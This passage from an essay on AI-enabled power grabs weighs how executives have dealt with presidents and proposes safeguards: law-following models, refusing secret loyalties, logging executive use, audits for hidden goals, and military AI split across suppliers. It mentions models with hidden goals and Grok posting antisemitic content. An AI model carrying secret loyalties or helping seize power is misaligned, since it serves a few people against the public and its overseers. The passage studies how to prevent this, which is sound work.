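Nonplus attributes most of the risk to routes that involve a head of government, including one who teams up with a leading AI company. If that is right, the most relevant conduct in the nine cases may be some executives' willingness to accommodate a president. Zuckerberg offered to help DOGE, and Paramount's owners made promises about CBS News while they needed approval for a merger. Amodei, however, refused the Pentagon's demand even though he could have lost a great deal. Alliances between executives and presidents can also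 be short-lived. Musk and Trump fell out less than a year after Musk endorsed him.

### Safeguards that do not depend on character

Public conduct reveals little about who would seize power, so it makes sense to make a takeover harder for everyone. Forethought recommends that AI companies train their models to follow the law and to refuse to insert secret loyalties. The companies should also log how even their most senior executives use the models, divide training among several teams, and let outside auditors look for hidden goals. Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person can command enough of it to stage a coup. In his interview with AXRP, Davidson suggests that one company's model could control a military robot while a rival's model could shut it down.

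The cases of X and xAI suggest that publishing a model's rules will not be enough. X's published code left out the most important numbers, and xAI's public copy of Grok's instructions lacked a sentence that helped produce antisemitic posts. Auditors would have to confirm that a company uses what it publishes.

Competition between suppliers has a better record. Google's threat to withdraw its search engine from Australia was much weaker once Microsoft offered a replacement. But competition also let the Pentagon get around Anthropic's refusal by signing with OpenAI. Having several suppliers makes it harder for the head of one AI company to seize power, but it may also make it easier for a head of government to find a company that will help.
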